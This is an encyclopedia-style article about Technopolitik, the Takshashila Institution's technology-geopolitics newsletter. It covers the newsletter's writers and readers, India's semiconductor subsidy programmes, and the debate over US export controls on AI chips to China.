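# Technopolitik, the Takshashila Institution's newsletter on technology geopolitics

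## What Technopolitik is, who writes it and who reads it

Technopolitik is a free newsletter about technology and international relations. Researchers at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank and school of public policy in Bengaluru, have written it since 2021 and publish it on Substack. It covers subjects such as computer chips, artificial intelligence, rare earth minerals, satellites and cyberattacks, and its writers usually judge events in these fields by what they mean for India.

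Much of the coverage is about AI hardware and who may buy it. Export controls are laws that require a firm to get a government licence before selling listed goods or technology abroad. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip developers use to train and run most large AI models. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines.

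### The institution and the national interest

The Takshashila Institution says it was founded in mid-2009, when Nitin Pai and others set out to build a "networked think tank" that would connect people over the internet without the usual office. It now has an office on Church Street in Bengaluru, and Pai is still its director. Besides doing research, it sells a 48-week postgraduate programme in public policy, shorter graduate certificates, and a 12-week course on technology and policy for technologists, lawyers, civil society and policymakers.

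In its appeal *Pay It Forward*, the Takshashila Institution says that fees do not cover the full cost of these courses and asks its roughly 10,000 alumni to give every year for five years. It also promises that it does not tailor research to a donor's preferences, but the appeal names no donors, so readers have little way to check this. One known supporter is the Infosys Foundation, which helped with the library, according to *The Takshashila Institution*, an entry in Give.do's charity directory.

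One research group at the Takshashila Institution, the High-Tech Geopolitics Programme, produces the newsletter. The programme lists its fields as AI, semiconductors, strategic minerals, open technology and advanced computing, and says its purpose is to explore the geopolitics of technology "from an Indian national interest perspective". The newsletter's one-line description ends in nearly the same words.

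In practice, writers apply the phrase in two steps. They describe an event abroad and ask what it changes for India's security, growth or access to technology, then say what the Indian government should do about it. In August 2021, for example, Arjun Gargeyas described China's growing influence over the technical standards for 5G, asked whether this mattered to a country like India, and then turned to possible responses. Bharath Reddy explained the reasoning behind this approach in *Technopolitik* in December 2022, writing that advanced technology is a means to peace and prosperity for all Indian citizens, so unhindered access to it is in the national interest.

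The programme talks about balancing growth, security, ethics and international cooperation but doesn't say how much weight each should get, so two writers could apply the same test to the same event and give opposite advice. Some of the weighting probably comes from the writers' general outlook. In an autobiographical page, *Where I overstate my case, exaggerate my achievements*, Pai says he founded the institution to champion India's national interest and constitutional values, and that he personally believes in individual liberty and free markets. The writers also don't apply the test in every item. Edition 49 carried a piece on TikTok's handling of American data and a history of the Soviet chip industry, neither of which mentions India.

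### From a fortnightly bulletin to several series

The oldest edition in the newsletter's podcast feed is the fifth, dated 28 July 2021. The sixth followed two weeks later, on 11 August. If the first four kept the same pace, Technopolitik began in early June of that year. It stayed roughly fortnightly for two years, averaging one edition every sixteen days up to edition 49 on 28 June 2023. Until then it also had an audio version, with episodes of about 15 to 30 minutes. *Technopolitik* on Apple Podcasts ends with edition 49.

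The newsletter has since become more frequent. Edition 127 appeared on 9 August 2025 and edition 157 on 2 May 2026, an average of one every nine days. Reletter's *Technopolitik*, a page in a commercial directory of newsletters, gives the frequency as twice a week. That fits February 2026, when the writers split their analysis of the Indian budget over three editions in about a week, much better than the surrounding months. Reletter also counted 232 issues when the main numbering stood at 149. The other eighty or so are presumably special editions and posts in separate series.

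Those series have multiplied. In the early years a single edition had several departments: Siliconpolitik for chips, Cyberpolitik for the internet, *Antariksh* Matters for space, and *Matsyanyaaya* for power politics, after the Sanskrit "law of the fish", by which the big eat the small. Today the Technopolitik site has separate sections for Siliconpolitik, Astropolitik (on space), Beyond Citations (which relates technology news to older scholarship) and Tracking ChinaTech.

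Edition 5 shows the newsletter's early format, with four signed pieces, each by a different writer. Pranay Kotasthane proposed joint semiconductor projects for the Quad, the grouping of India, the United States, Japan and Australia. Aditya Pareek wrote about rare earths, Nitansha Bansal about the Pegasus spyware revelations, and Prateek Waghre about the harms that people attribute to social media and messaging services. An advertisement in the middle gives the closing date for a Takshashila certificate course, and the edition ends with a "Reading Menu" of five books and reports.

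Nearly five years later, Kotasthane's *#157 Tech Geopolitics ICYMI* has the same parts in different proportions. Kotasthane alone comments on five recent events, including a blocked takeover in China and a new rare earth refinery in Malaysia. A reading list headed "HomeWork" has three entries, and an advertisement for the postgraduate programme follows.

Both editions also promote the institution's other work. Waghre's piece in edition 5 is a digest of a Takshashila working paper. In edition 157, one of the five items relays an essay by Pai, and the reading list opens with a paper by Kotasthane himself. This is ordinary practice for a think tank, but a newsletter item often repeats the argument of the paper behind it without adding any support.

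In edition 39, of 11 January 2023, the writers made forecasts for the coming year. Aditya Ramanathan, writing "against my better judgement", expected the government to publish a space policy. He thought it would favour private companies but keep the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), the state space agency, at the centre. He also expected it to address liability for damage, perhaps through a fund that companies pay into. Bharath Reddy expected wider use of India's digital public infrastructure, the state-backed systems for payments, identity and data sharing, and thought Parliament would pass bills on data protection and telecommunications. Shailesh Chitnis expected challenges to Apple's and Google's control of their app stores, and a first draft of a law to replace the Information Technology Act of 2000. Saurabh Todi's piece on the proposed pandemic treaty mostly described the negotiating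 timetable.

The introduction to the edition suggested taking stock at the end of the year, but that does not seem to have happened. A rough score is still possible. The space policy came out in 2023, and Avinash Shet and Lokendra Sharma (2025), in *Technopolitik: A Technology Geopolitics Survey*, call it a "ringing endorsement" of the private sector. Ramanathan did less well on ISRO's role, since under the policy the agency was to concentrate on research and pass mature systems to industry. Parliament passed both of the bills that Reddy named, but the draft that Chitnis expected did not appear. The correct predictions were mostly about things the government had already announced, and Ramanathan himself called the release of the policy "the easy part", so they are weak evidence of the writers' foresight on harder questions.

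### The writers

Of the four people who signed pieces in edition 5, only Kotasthane, the institution's deputy director and the programme's chair, is on the programme's current team page. He writes mainly on semiconductors and related industrial policy, and increasingly on China.

Bharath Reddy and Sridhar Krishna write most of the AI coverage. Reddy wrote about open-source software before he turned to AI, and in January 2023 he argued that G20 governments should buy proprietary programs only where no open-source one is available. Krishna presented the programme's yearly report on AI governance in edition 151 and has also written about a physics experiment relevant to the debate between Einstein and Bohr. Shobhankita Reddy covers Chinese technology, including Beijing's guidelines for generative AI in schools. Arindam Goswami writes about hardware supply chains and technology denial, the use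 of export controls or other means to keep a technology from a rival.

Ashwin Prasad Rao writes mainly about space. He and Satya Sahu also wrote two posts in January 2025 on the AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule that would have capped sales of advanced GPUs by country but was repealed that May. Sahu had earlier written on India's regulation of online gaming. Adya Madhavan covers military technology and has a separate newsletter on it, *Grammar of War*. The Takshashila Institution has published Madhavan's papers on China's exports of armed drones and on military AI. Lokendra Sharma writes Beyond Citations. Anwesha Sen, the programme's assistant manager, curates the newsletter and sometimes contributes.

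Many of these writers are research analysts, and turnover is high. Gargeyas and Waghre, who wrote much of the early material on standards and online platforms, are no longer on the team page, and neither are Sahu and Shobhankita Reddy. A position in Technopolitik is best credited to the person who signed it, because views may differ between 2021 and 2026 only because the author changed.

### What is known of the readers

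The Takshashila Institution has published no readership figure for Technopolitik. Its page *Our Scholars keep busy. They write a lot of Newsletters* lists over 3,000 subscribers for its China bulletin, over 10,000 for a blog on the *People's Daily*, and over 11,000 for *Anticipating the Unintended*, which Kotasthane writes with a co-author. The page gives no number for Technopolitik or for most of the other newsletters, so the omission is only weak evidence of a small audience.

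Posts on the newsletter's site get few reactions. Edition 157, which is first on the site's list of popular posts, has ten, and most of the others on the list have between five and eight. People who read a newsletter by email seldom react on the website, so the audience must be larger, but these counts don't show by how much.

Outside attention goes to the writers more than to the newsletter. Kotasthane was a guest on *India's technology competition with China*, a 2023 podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, and *The Indian Express* quoted him in March 2025, according to the Takshashila Institution. The magazine India's World runs articles by Kotasthane, Bharath Reddy and Goswami under their own names. This is evidence of their standing as commentators, but there is no clear evidence that officials or outside scholars use the newsletter itself. Shet and Sharma's survey report clearly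 cites the newsletter's January 2025 post on the AI Diffusion Framework, but the same programme produced that report.

The course advertisements suggest that the editors are writing for professionals interested in public policy, many of them perhaps already alumni. No reader data support this inference.

### The public survey

The programme gave the newsletter's name to an opinion survey, but Shet and Sharma, who ran it, did not ask respondents whether they read Technopolitik. Their online form had ten multiple-choice questions and drew 502 anonymous responses in November and December 2024. The largest groups were the private sector, with 202 respondents, and the defence and security forces, with 108. Thirty respondents said they worked in government. The responses show that the programme can reach several hundred people interested in technology geopolitics, though not how many of them read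 the newsletter.

| Question | Most common answer | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Priority in technology development | Collaborate with the US, UK and France (43.8%) | Develop indigenous technology (36.1%) |
| Key partner for critical technologies | United States (45.4%) | Israel (20.5%) |
| Model for AI regulation | Japan (35.7%) | European Union (30.3%) |
| First priority in semiconductors | Build a few fabrication plants (49.8%) | Start many design companies (44.8%) |
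| Security of foreign hardware and software | Controls in critical sectors (53.4%) | Supply chain policy and international cooperation (31.3%) |
| Private companies in space | Compete with ISRO in all areas (60.8%) | Handle launches while ISRO does research (26.7%) |

Shet and Sharma say they collected the answers "in a non-scientific manner with no sampling involved". But they also present the results as what "Indian people" think and as a possible guide for policymakers, which a self-selected group cannot support. Publicity for the findings came largely from Sharma and Shet themselves, who wrote the *India's World* article about them, *It's the economy, stupid*.

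The wording of the options probably influenced some answers. Respondents could choose collaboration "for rapid technological development" or indigenous technology "even if it is not the best in class", so only the second option mentioned a drawback. The option for the Japanese model of AI regulation mentioned education and literacy, while the Chinese one described the government as being in charge, which may partly explain Japan's narrow lead and China's 4.4%.

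Results from small groups should also be read with care. In the report, equal shares of government respondents (36.7%, or eleven people each) favoured improving the investment climate at home and arranging temporary work abroad for Indian technologists. The defence group's answers are more interesting because the group is larger. It preferred Israel to the United States as a technology partner, by 35.2% to 31.5%.

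One of the report's main conclusions is that respondents saw the importance of talent, but this depends on how their answers are counted. Asked to rank five sources of national power, 21.7% put talent first, compared with 14.9% for technology and 14.1% for military strength. But the report's stated method is to add up all the ranks, so that the lowest total wins. By that method, economic power still leads with 1,174 points, followed by technology with 1,418, military power with 1,532 and talent with 1,580, with soft power last. Half of the respondents placed talent fourth or last.

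## How India should build a chip industry

The programme recommends that India specialise within the global chip industry rather than aim for self-sufficiency. Many governments are paying to bring the whole supply chain home, but the Takshashila Institution's *Siliconpolitik* argues that India should instead use its strength in chip design to hold strategic positions in the chain.

Making a chip has three main stages. Engineers first design the circuit with specialised software. A factory called a fab then prints it on silicon wafers, and a packaging plant cuts up the wafers, tests the chips and encloses them. Different companies often handle different stages. "Fabless" firms such as Nvidia design and sell chips but pay other companies to make them.

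Fabs are the expensive part of building a chip industry. Tata Electronics is building India's first commercial silicon fab at Dholera, in Gujarat, for about $10 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A fab's "node" is a label for its technology, given in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean newer technology. The best AI and phone chips need nodes of about 5 nm or below, but many chips in cars, appliances and machinery use older nodes such as 28 nm or 90 nm.

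In edition 6, of August 2021, Kotasthane summarised an assessment of India's position that he and three colleagues had made. They found that the country's main strength was its many experienced design engineers. But local design firms struggled because they did little research, paid heavily for other companies' intellectual property and had trouble raising money. In fabrication, the government had made several false starts by pursuing the newest nodes, although the opportunities were in older nodes and speciality chips. Packaging was "prohibitively expensive" in India, which had no fabs to supply packaging plants and few device makers to buy from them.

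India's advantage is therefore more in design labour than in design companies. Its engineers mostly provide services and seldom own the products they work on, as *India's Semiconductor Mission 2.0* in India's World also points out. The programme's position depends on getting some of them to found Indian chip firms, which is hard.

### Partners for chips and minerals

The other half of the position is that India should work with partner countries. In edition 5 (July 2021), Kotasthane proposed that the Quad start with chips because its technology agenda had grown too broad to produce results. *Siliconpolitik: The Case for a Quad Semiconductor Partnership*, a paper he wrote for a Singapore institute that April, had made the case at greater length, arguing that each of the four countries is strong in a different part of the supply chain.

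His first proposal was a joint investment fund that would plan new fabs across the four countries, at older nodes as well as the newest, and sponsor new technical standards. It would also pay for a centre of excellence in each country. Australia might work on new materials, Japan on manufacturing equipment, and India and the United States on chip designs.

The second proposal was that governments should encourage alliances between companies. Kotasthane's model was a 1992 report by the US National Research Council, which identified sixteen kinds of alliance between American and Japanese chip firms. He argued that looser export controls within the Quad would make it easier for firms to license technology to each other, and that lighter investment screening would help joint development and acquisitions.

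He did not say how large the fund should be or how to decide which country would get a fab, although all four governments had reason to want one at home. On 24 September 2021, the Quad leaders announced a chip supply chain initiative, which *The Quad Makes the First Siliconpolitik Move* (Kotasthane, 2021) analysed soon afterwards. The leaders agreed to map capacity and look for weak points, but they did not agree to invest together.

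Companies formed alliances anyway, but not through the Quad. Tata's technology partner at Dholera is PSMC, from Taiwan, which is outside the Quad. Japan's Fujifilm plans to invest about ₹700 crore (₹7 billion) in a materials plant there, and Sumitomo Chemical will supply chemicals, according to Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026). These deals support the argument for foreign partners but give little reason to think the Quad was the right way to arrange them.

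Edition 5 also carried Aditya Pareek's item on rare earths, the metals used in the magnets of electric motors, drones and submarines. A dispute between China and Japan in 2010 had shown the danger of relying on Chinese supplies. Yet China's rare-earth exports in the first half of 2021 were 25.3% higher than a year earlier and 16.5% higher than in 2019. Pareek expected diversification to take years, and the alternatives were risky too. Myanmar, the third-largest source of mined rare earths, had just had a military coup, and fears for its shipments had pushed up the price of dysprosium oxide by nearly 60% in a month.

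By May 2026 Kotasthane was more hopeful. Lynas, an Australian company, had begun refining heavy rare earths (the group that includes dysprosium) in Malaysia, apparently the first commercial production outside China in twenty years. He called this a direct result of Beijing's export restrictions, which had made depending on China less attractive and so sped up the diversification that Beijing wanted to prevent.

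The mechanism is plausible, but the Lynas example also shows that it works slowly. Lynas ran its Malaysian refinery for more than a decade, with Japanese backing that followed the 2010 dispute, before producing heavy rare earths there. Kotasthane acknowledges that a single refinery still leaves China in control of most processing. Technopolitik's *#162 Decoding EU Chips Act 2.0* advises India to buy mines abroad jointly with the European Union and to expand processing at home.

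### What the state should pay for and own

In edition 49 (June 2023), Revati Gandekar used the Soviet Union to show the dangers of an isolated, state-run chip industry. The Soviet government spent heavily on research and in 1958 founded a new city, Zelenograd, to make semiconductors. But committees with little technical knowledge chose the technologies and set production targets, and factories had no commercial reason to improve. In 1973–74, Soviet output was only about 2% of the American level. Engineers increasingly copied Western chips, including an Intel processor, which deepened the country's dependence and discouraged original work.

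Gandekar blames government control above all, but she also lists ideology, poor infrastructure, scarce materials and Cold War rivalry, and she doesn't try to separate their effects. She wrongly credits Soviet scientists with the first silicon planar transistor, which came from Fairchild, a Californian company. Her account is a fair warning against central planning, but it is less relevant to a programme like India's, in which the state subsidises private companies that work with foreign partners.

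That programme is the India Semiconductor Mission, which the government launched in December 2021 with ₹76,000 crore, or about $10 billion at the time. It pays its share of a plant's cost during construction, so annual spending roughly tracks how much is being built. In August 2024, Technopolitik carried a post by Kotasthane that looked beyond the budget speech and examined the money allotted to the programme.

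India initially budgeted ₹6,903 crore ($832 million) for the chip industry in 2024–25. This included $500 million for packaging and $180 million for fabs, according to Manoj (2024) in *Union Budget 2024-25*. Analytics India Magazine's *Budget 2025* reports that the government later cut the total to ₹3,816 crore.

The gap between chip budgets and actual spending was still there in February 2026. *Calm Down and Keep Executing* (2026), published on the institution's blog in the same week as the newsletter's budget editions, compared the two at greater length. Packaging was doing best, with payments rising steadily. The government had spent almost nothing on modernising its own research fab at Mohali, and had paid nothing towards Dholera in 2023–24 or 2024–25, despite budgeting for it in both years. The scheme for display factories had attracted no interest.

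The cabinet approved the Dholera project only at the end of February 2024, so the zero for 2023–24 provides almost no evidence about construction. The zero for 2024–25 is better evidence of delay, although slow paperwork can also hold up payments.

The blog's most damaging finding for the government is that in design, where the programme sees India's advantage, the incentive for firms has paid out much less than its budget. It paid nothing in 2022–23, 15% of its ₹200 crore budget in 2023–24, 34% in 2024–25 and 52% in 2025–26, though the last figure must be an estimate because the year had not ended. The blog gives three reasons: the rules excluded firms with substantial foreign funding, founders were unsure what rights the government would have over their intellectual property, and the agency in charge, the state-run Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), was also active in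 chip design.

In edition 157, Kotasthane argues that Taiwan succeeded because its planners assumed that companies spun off from public research should be private. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) trained engineers, developed technology and transferred it to separate companies, including TSMC, now the world's largest contract chipmaker. Among India's public bodies, the Centre for Development of Telematics (C-DOT) built competitive telephone switches and Bharat Electronics (BEL) developed valuable military technology. But both treated private firms as vendors and kept the intellectual property, which then "did not compound".

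TSMC was only partly private. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of its starting capital and let it run as a business. The comparison supports giving firms control of their technology and management, but it doesn't show that the state should stay out of ownership. People who want more public money in fabs could equally cite it.

### The second phase

The cabinet approved ₹127,500 crore for Semicon 2.0, the second phase of the Mission, on 15 July 2026, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*. That is about two-thirds more than the first phase. When the ministry published the rules on 31 August, Kotasthane (2026) compared them with the earlier ones in *Semicon 2.0 Gets the Big Things Right*, a post on the institution's website.

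| Public support for | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon fabs | 50% of capital cost | 40% |
| Display fabs | Up to 50% | 35% |
| Packaging | 50% | 35% for advanced, 25% for older types |
| Start-ups designing chips | Refund of up to half of eligible costs | Seed money, then equity or royalty finance |
| Sales of Indian-designed chips | 4–6% of net sales | 9% |
| Research and training | No separate funds | Up to 75% of project cost |

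Much of this is what the programme had asked for. Design support now comes early enough to help new firms, and there is money for research, training and shared design tools. Kotasthane also praises the new subsidies for makers of materials and equipment, and the higher rate for advanced packaging. He still sees no strategic reason to subsidise display fabs.

Kotasthane's main objection is that the government will now own parts of companies and their technology. For chips meant for defence, telecoms and critical infrastructure, C-DAC will run the bidding and co-own the results. He accepts that this protects publicly funded designs from foreign control, but expects it to deter venture investors, who want a company to own its technology outright. Co-ownership also resembles the mistake he found at C-DOT and BEL.

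With commercial start-ups, he worries about how officials will value the government's shares and when they will sell them. He speculates that fear of auditors will make officials too slow to accept losses, which are normal in venture investing. As one solution, he suggests that the state match private investors' money and take non-voting shares. The rules on foreign money are looser, but Indian citizens or Overseas Citizens of India must still own and control the firm. Kotasthane had wanted any company registered in India to qualify.

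Kotasthane also doubts that the 9% sales incentive will create demand, because Indian device makers prefer established foreign suppliers. The Mission's office alone must now manage ten categories of support, including equity and royalties, and he considers the office's capacity the most important factor in the scheme.

The government hasn't adopted the programme's view of self-sufficiency. The rules name a "self-reliant" industry as a goal, and officials want to meet 75% of domestic chip demand by 2030 (IANS, *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0*, 2026). India looks very unlikely to reach that target with chips made entirely in the country. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge, expects the first wafer from the Dholera plant in 2028 (Hindustan Times, *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028*, 2026). In early 2024 he had spoken of December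 2026.

Tata Electronics says construction is at an advanced stage and on track. But Hsiao (2026) reported in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm* that the fab will start at 90 nm rather than the 28 nm Tata had advertised. This is a setback for Tata's plan, though less so for the programme, which recommended older nodes in 2021. The planned products include a range of transistors for Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker.

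Packaging has gone much better than the 2021 assessment suggested. Nine of the twelve projects approved in the first phase are packaging plants, and the three companies in commercial production by July 2026 all do packaging, according to Prokerala's *Centre approves 'Semicon 2.0' with Rs 1,27,500 crore outlay* (2026). By September, five of the twelve were producing, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026). Large subsidies evidently overcame the cost problem Kotasthane and his colleagues identified, but it is not yet clear that the plants can compete without subsidies.

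Design remains behind. The first phase was supposed to support 100 start-ups and reached 24.

### The case for larger fab subsidies

Supporters of larger subsidies can point to India's earlier failures. In 2007 the government offered to pay only 20% of a fab's capital cost in special economic zones, and few companies were interested. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) lists inadequate incentives among the reasons. The government raised its offer to 50% for all nodes in 2022, and the Dholera project followed. Outlook Business' *$10 Billion Bet* explains that upfront money can also compensate investors for problems with tax and trade policy that the electronics ministry cannot fix.

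The United States is a more recent example. Congress funded a large subsidy programme, and by early 2026 companies were building fabs there rapidly. ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026) presents this as a success for industrial policy, but ChinaTalk produced the discussion with a newsletter by former leaders of the programme, who have an interest in its reputation. Global demand for chips was also rising fast, so companies might have built some of the fabs without the subsidies.

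There is also a security argument for building fabs. NITI Aayog's *Future of India Semiconductor Industry* (2026), a roadmap from the government's think tank, calls for a "sovereign and resilient" industry. A country that only designs chips depends on foreign fabs, and a foreign government could cut off access to them, much as the United States restricts sales of advanced GPUs. Unlike a design firm, a fab also attracts suppliers, as Fujifilm's plans at Dholera suggest.

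The programme's best reply is that a fab brings new dependencies. Indian plants still import their equipment, wafers, gases and speciality chemicals, so a hostile supplier could stop their production. The same money could also support many more design firms, but this second point is largely untested because the design incentive paid out only about ₹30 crore in 2023–24. Its poor results don't show whether design firms are a bad investment or would succeed with better rules.

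The second phase should produce some of the missing evidence. Vaishnaw says cutting fab support from 50% to 40% won't put off global chipmakers (Kumar, 2026, *Lower fab subsidy will not dent India's appeal to global chipmakers*). If no serious company applies to build another silicon fab during the three-year application period, the case for larger subsidies will be stronger, although state governments' own incentives will complicate the comparison. If several apply, the first phase probably paid more than it needed to.

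The useful way to compare fabs and design is by how much each earns from paying customers per rupee of public money. The government will have this figure for the design firms it supports, because the 9% incentive depends on their net sales. It would need the same figure from Dholera, along with the share of the fab's output that is Indian-designed chips. The review due after three years may come too early to judge Dholera, which will have been producing for about a year at most.

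A fab that loses money in normal years might still be worth having if it kept running in a crisis, so sales can't settle the security argument. To judge whether the Dholera fab would keep running, the government would need to know which of the fab's machines, spare parts and chemicals come from a single foreign supplier, and how long it could operate without each of them.

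## US–China competition and the case against technology denial

Two of the most popular posts on Technopolitik explain the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, in its last days in office. The framework sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, such as Britain and Japan, could have bought advanced AI chips freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not have bought them. India was in the middle group, whose buyers would have faced quantity limits and security conditions.

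Indian readers worried about a limit of 50,000 GPUs. In the second post, *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, Sahu and Rao (2025) explained that this limit applied to only one of several routes for obtaining chips. The framework counted chips by processing power, which the post expresses as a number of Nvidia H100s.

| Route | Limit, in H100s or their equivalent | Main condition |
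|---|---|---|
| Licence exemption | 1,700 a year for each company | No frontier AI development |
| One-time licence | 50,000 for all of India until 2027, or 100,000 with a US–India agreement | First come, first served |
| National Validated End User | 100,000 for each company in 2025, rising to 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027 | American security standards and a supply chain independent of China |

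An Indian drug-discovery firm that wanted 1,000 H100s could therefore have bought them without a licence. A start-up that wanted 10,000 to train a large model would have needed one, and would have used up a fifth of the national allowance. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, was planning for a total of 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs, which would have fitted within the allowance. By 2027, a data-centre company with validated status could have had three times as many H100s as xAI's Colossus, then the largest publicly known AI cluster. Its 2025 limit of 100,000 H100s would have allowed about 45,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have about 2.2 times the processing power.

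The largest route, however, depended on diplomacy. Sahu and Rao thought Washington would grant validated status only after the two governments exchanged assurances, and they advised New Delhi to seek these and to help Indian firms meet the security standards. They also warned that firms meeting the conditions would tie themselves to American technology. For the long term, they recommended exploring hardware based on RISC-V, an open chip architecture.

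Sahu and Rao's main point is sound, and it is stronger than they realised. They say Meta trained Llama 3 on 350,000 H100s, which would make India's limits look tight, but that was roughly the total number Meta planned to own. It trained Llama 3 on clusters of about 24,000. In April 2026 Kotasthane, from the same programme, repeated the misreading that Sahu and Rao had corrected, writing that the framework would have capped India's imports at 50,000 H100-equivalents.

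The Trump administration repealed the framework in May 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. The Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* welcomed the decision. It accepted that India could have obtained all the chips it wanted for several years under the framework, but objected to the uncertainty. Multinationals' technology centres in India might have had to seek permission to buy chips, or found the national allowance already used up, and investment and skilled people might have moved to countries in the top group. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, saw a related risk for the United States, that countries in the middle group might slowly drift towards open-source AI to escape American control.

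The institution also argued that the Indian government could now rethink buying GPUs itself, because companies were free to buy their own. This fits poorly with its prediction of an "era of export controls". If access can change with each administration, the government still has some reason to hold a reserve.

### Kotasthane's argument about chips

*Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (Kotasthane 2026), a Takshashila paper recommended in edition 157, made the general case against technology denial. American policy had by then changed direction several times. The Biden administration stopped sales of leading AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. The Trump administration banned the H20 in April 2025, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, then allowed it again in July. Beijing then told Chinese companies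 to stop buying it. In January 2026, Washington agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, with a 25% charge going to the US government.

The reasoning behind the controls is that without advanced chips, or the machines to make them, China will lack the computing power it needs for capable AI. Kotasthane accepts the first part of this argument. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was stuck at 7 nm while TSMC had moved to 3 nm, and he thinks the controls may have gained the United States two or three years in chipmaking. But he says the second part has proved wrong, because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, built competitive systems anyway. Chinese firms made up for weaker chips with plentiful energy, more efficient model designs and a large engineering workforce. He would consider keeping the limits on the most advanced lithography machines,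 which print circuits on wafers, but not those on chips.

DeepSeek is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it trained its models on Nvidia chips. A January post (Takshashila Institution, 2026) reports a US congressional committee's finding that Nvidia also gave DeepSeek extensive technical help. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), another of the institution's papers, cites DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training its R1 model and contrasts it with the hundreds of millions that American labs spend. But that sum covered only teaching an existing model to reason, and building the underlying model cost millions more. The paper also reports a White House official's accusation that Moonshot had copied the abilities of an Anthropic model by training on its outputs, and had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. These cases suggest that American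 technology still reaches Chinese labs despite the controls, but they don't show that the labs could do as well without American chips.

The more original part of Kotasthane's paper is about India. He calls it a "consumer-integrator" because it imports chips and models and earns its money by building them into services. He argues that India gains from having several competing suppliers because it can't produce everything itself, and that a successful American policy of denial would leave it with only one. He rules out Huawei's AI chips on security grounds. He treats Chinese open-weight models differently because they run on other companies' hardware and businesses can retrain them to remove censorship. But he excludes their use in defence and critical infrastructure, because a hidden trigger planted during training can survive that retraining.

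Kotasthane draws the consequences as two feedback loops. If Nvidia sells to China, Chinese developers keep using its technology and funding its research. If it can't, China works harder on substitutes, improves them, and takes revenue from Nvidia. He points out that India gets Chinese open-weight models in both cases. India's loss from denial must then come mainly from having a weaker American supplier with less reason to offer good terms.

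That is a weak reason to oppose the controls. He does not estimate how much Chinese revenue Nvidia would have to lose before Indian buyers were affected. When advanced chips are scarce, keeping them out of China could leave more for India. His argument for several suppliers is stronger because it depends only on American policy being unpredictable.

### The case for controls

Supporters of controls think the amount of computing power still matters a great deal. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), estimates what China could gain from the H200 decision. The rule caps exports at half of sales to American customers. US sales of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip were a little under two million in the previous year, so the paper puts the limit at about 890,000 GPUs. It concludes that exports on this scale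 would substantially strengthen China's best AI developers and let them serve far more users. Some of the benefit would also reach the Chinese military, because nobody can reliably control who uses the chips.

The rule is meant to control this by requiring exporters and buyers to submit plans for checking customers and securing the chips, and to list remote users in countries of concern. But IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, has almost no leverage once the chips are in China. It also predicts that the 25% charge will raise little money and may face a legal challenge. This brief refers to "millions" of chips, which is hard to reconcile with the 890,000 in the other brief.

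Both briefs describe possible outcomes, none of which occurred for months. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that on 22 April 2026 the US commerce secretary said Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China because Beijing had not let companies buy them. It also says China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95% to under 60%.

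These figures fit Kotasthane's loop of Chinese substitution, but they also count against its implied remedy of selling China more chips. Beijing turned down good American chips when Washington offered them, so selling more may no longer keep China dependent, even if it might have in 2022.

The two sides also disagree about whether China is short of computing power. IAPS says H200s would let Chinese labs run AI services on a scale they can't manage now. But Kotasthane and colleagues report that Chinese cloud providers have idle capacity for running models and that older chips do this work well enough. They add that Alibaba, which has the most GPUs in China, also releases the most open-weight models, so a shortage of chips can't be the main reason for giving models away. Both accounts could be partly right, since China could have a surplus of older chips and still lack good ones for training.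 Kotasthane and colleagues quote Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, as saying that Chinese models run six to nine months behind American ones. One would expect a lag of that size if the controls slow China down without stopping it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes a similar middle position, that controls on hardware alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI.

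Recent events support Kotasthane's view of who bears the burden of technology denial. In November 2026 Washington put new curbs on chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) quotes an American expert who says these countries had served as transshipment routes. Closing the routes makes controls on China more effective, but ordinary buyers in the four countries now face more scrutiny. India could end up in the same position if Chinese labs began to rent computing power there.

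### Mythos and the Manus veto

In April 2026 supporters of controls gained a new example. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that the company delayed its public release while American firms patched their systems. Supporters said that China, with more chips, might have trained such a model first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

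In edition 157, Kotasthane raised three objections. He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, because a model like Mythos doesn't change the balance of power between states as the bomb did. He argued that India should see AI as a general-purpose technology, which India wants to be widely available. He also disputed the assumption that China would use such a model to attack while the United States would use it to defend, since both have carried out cyberattacks. The third objection, and the most important for India, was that if AI can find thousands of unpatched flaws in major software, every country that runs the software is at risk, whoever trained the model. He concluded that India should improve its defences instead of drawing lessons about chip exports.

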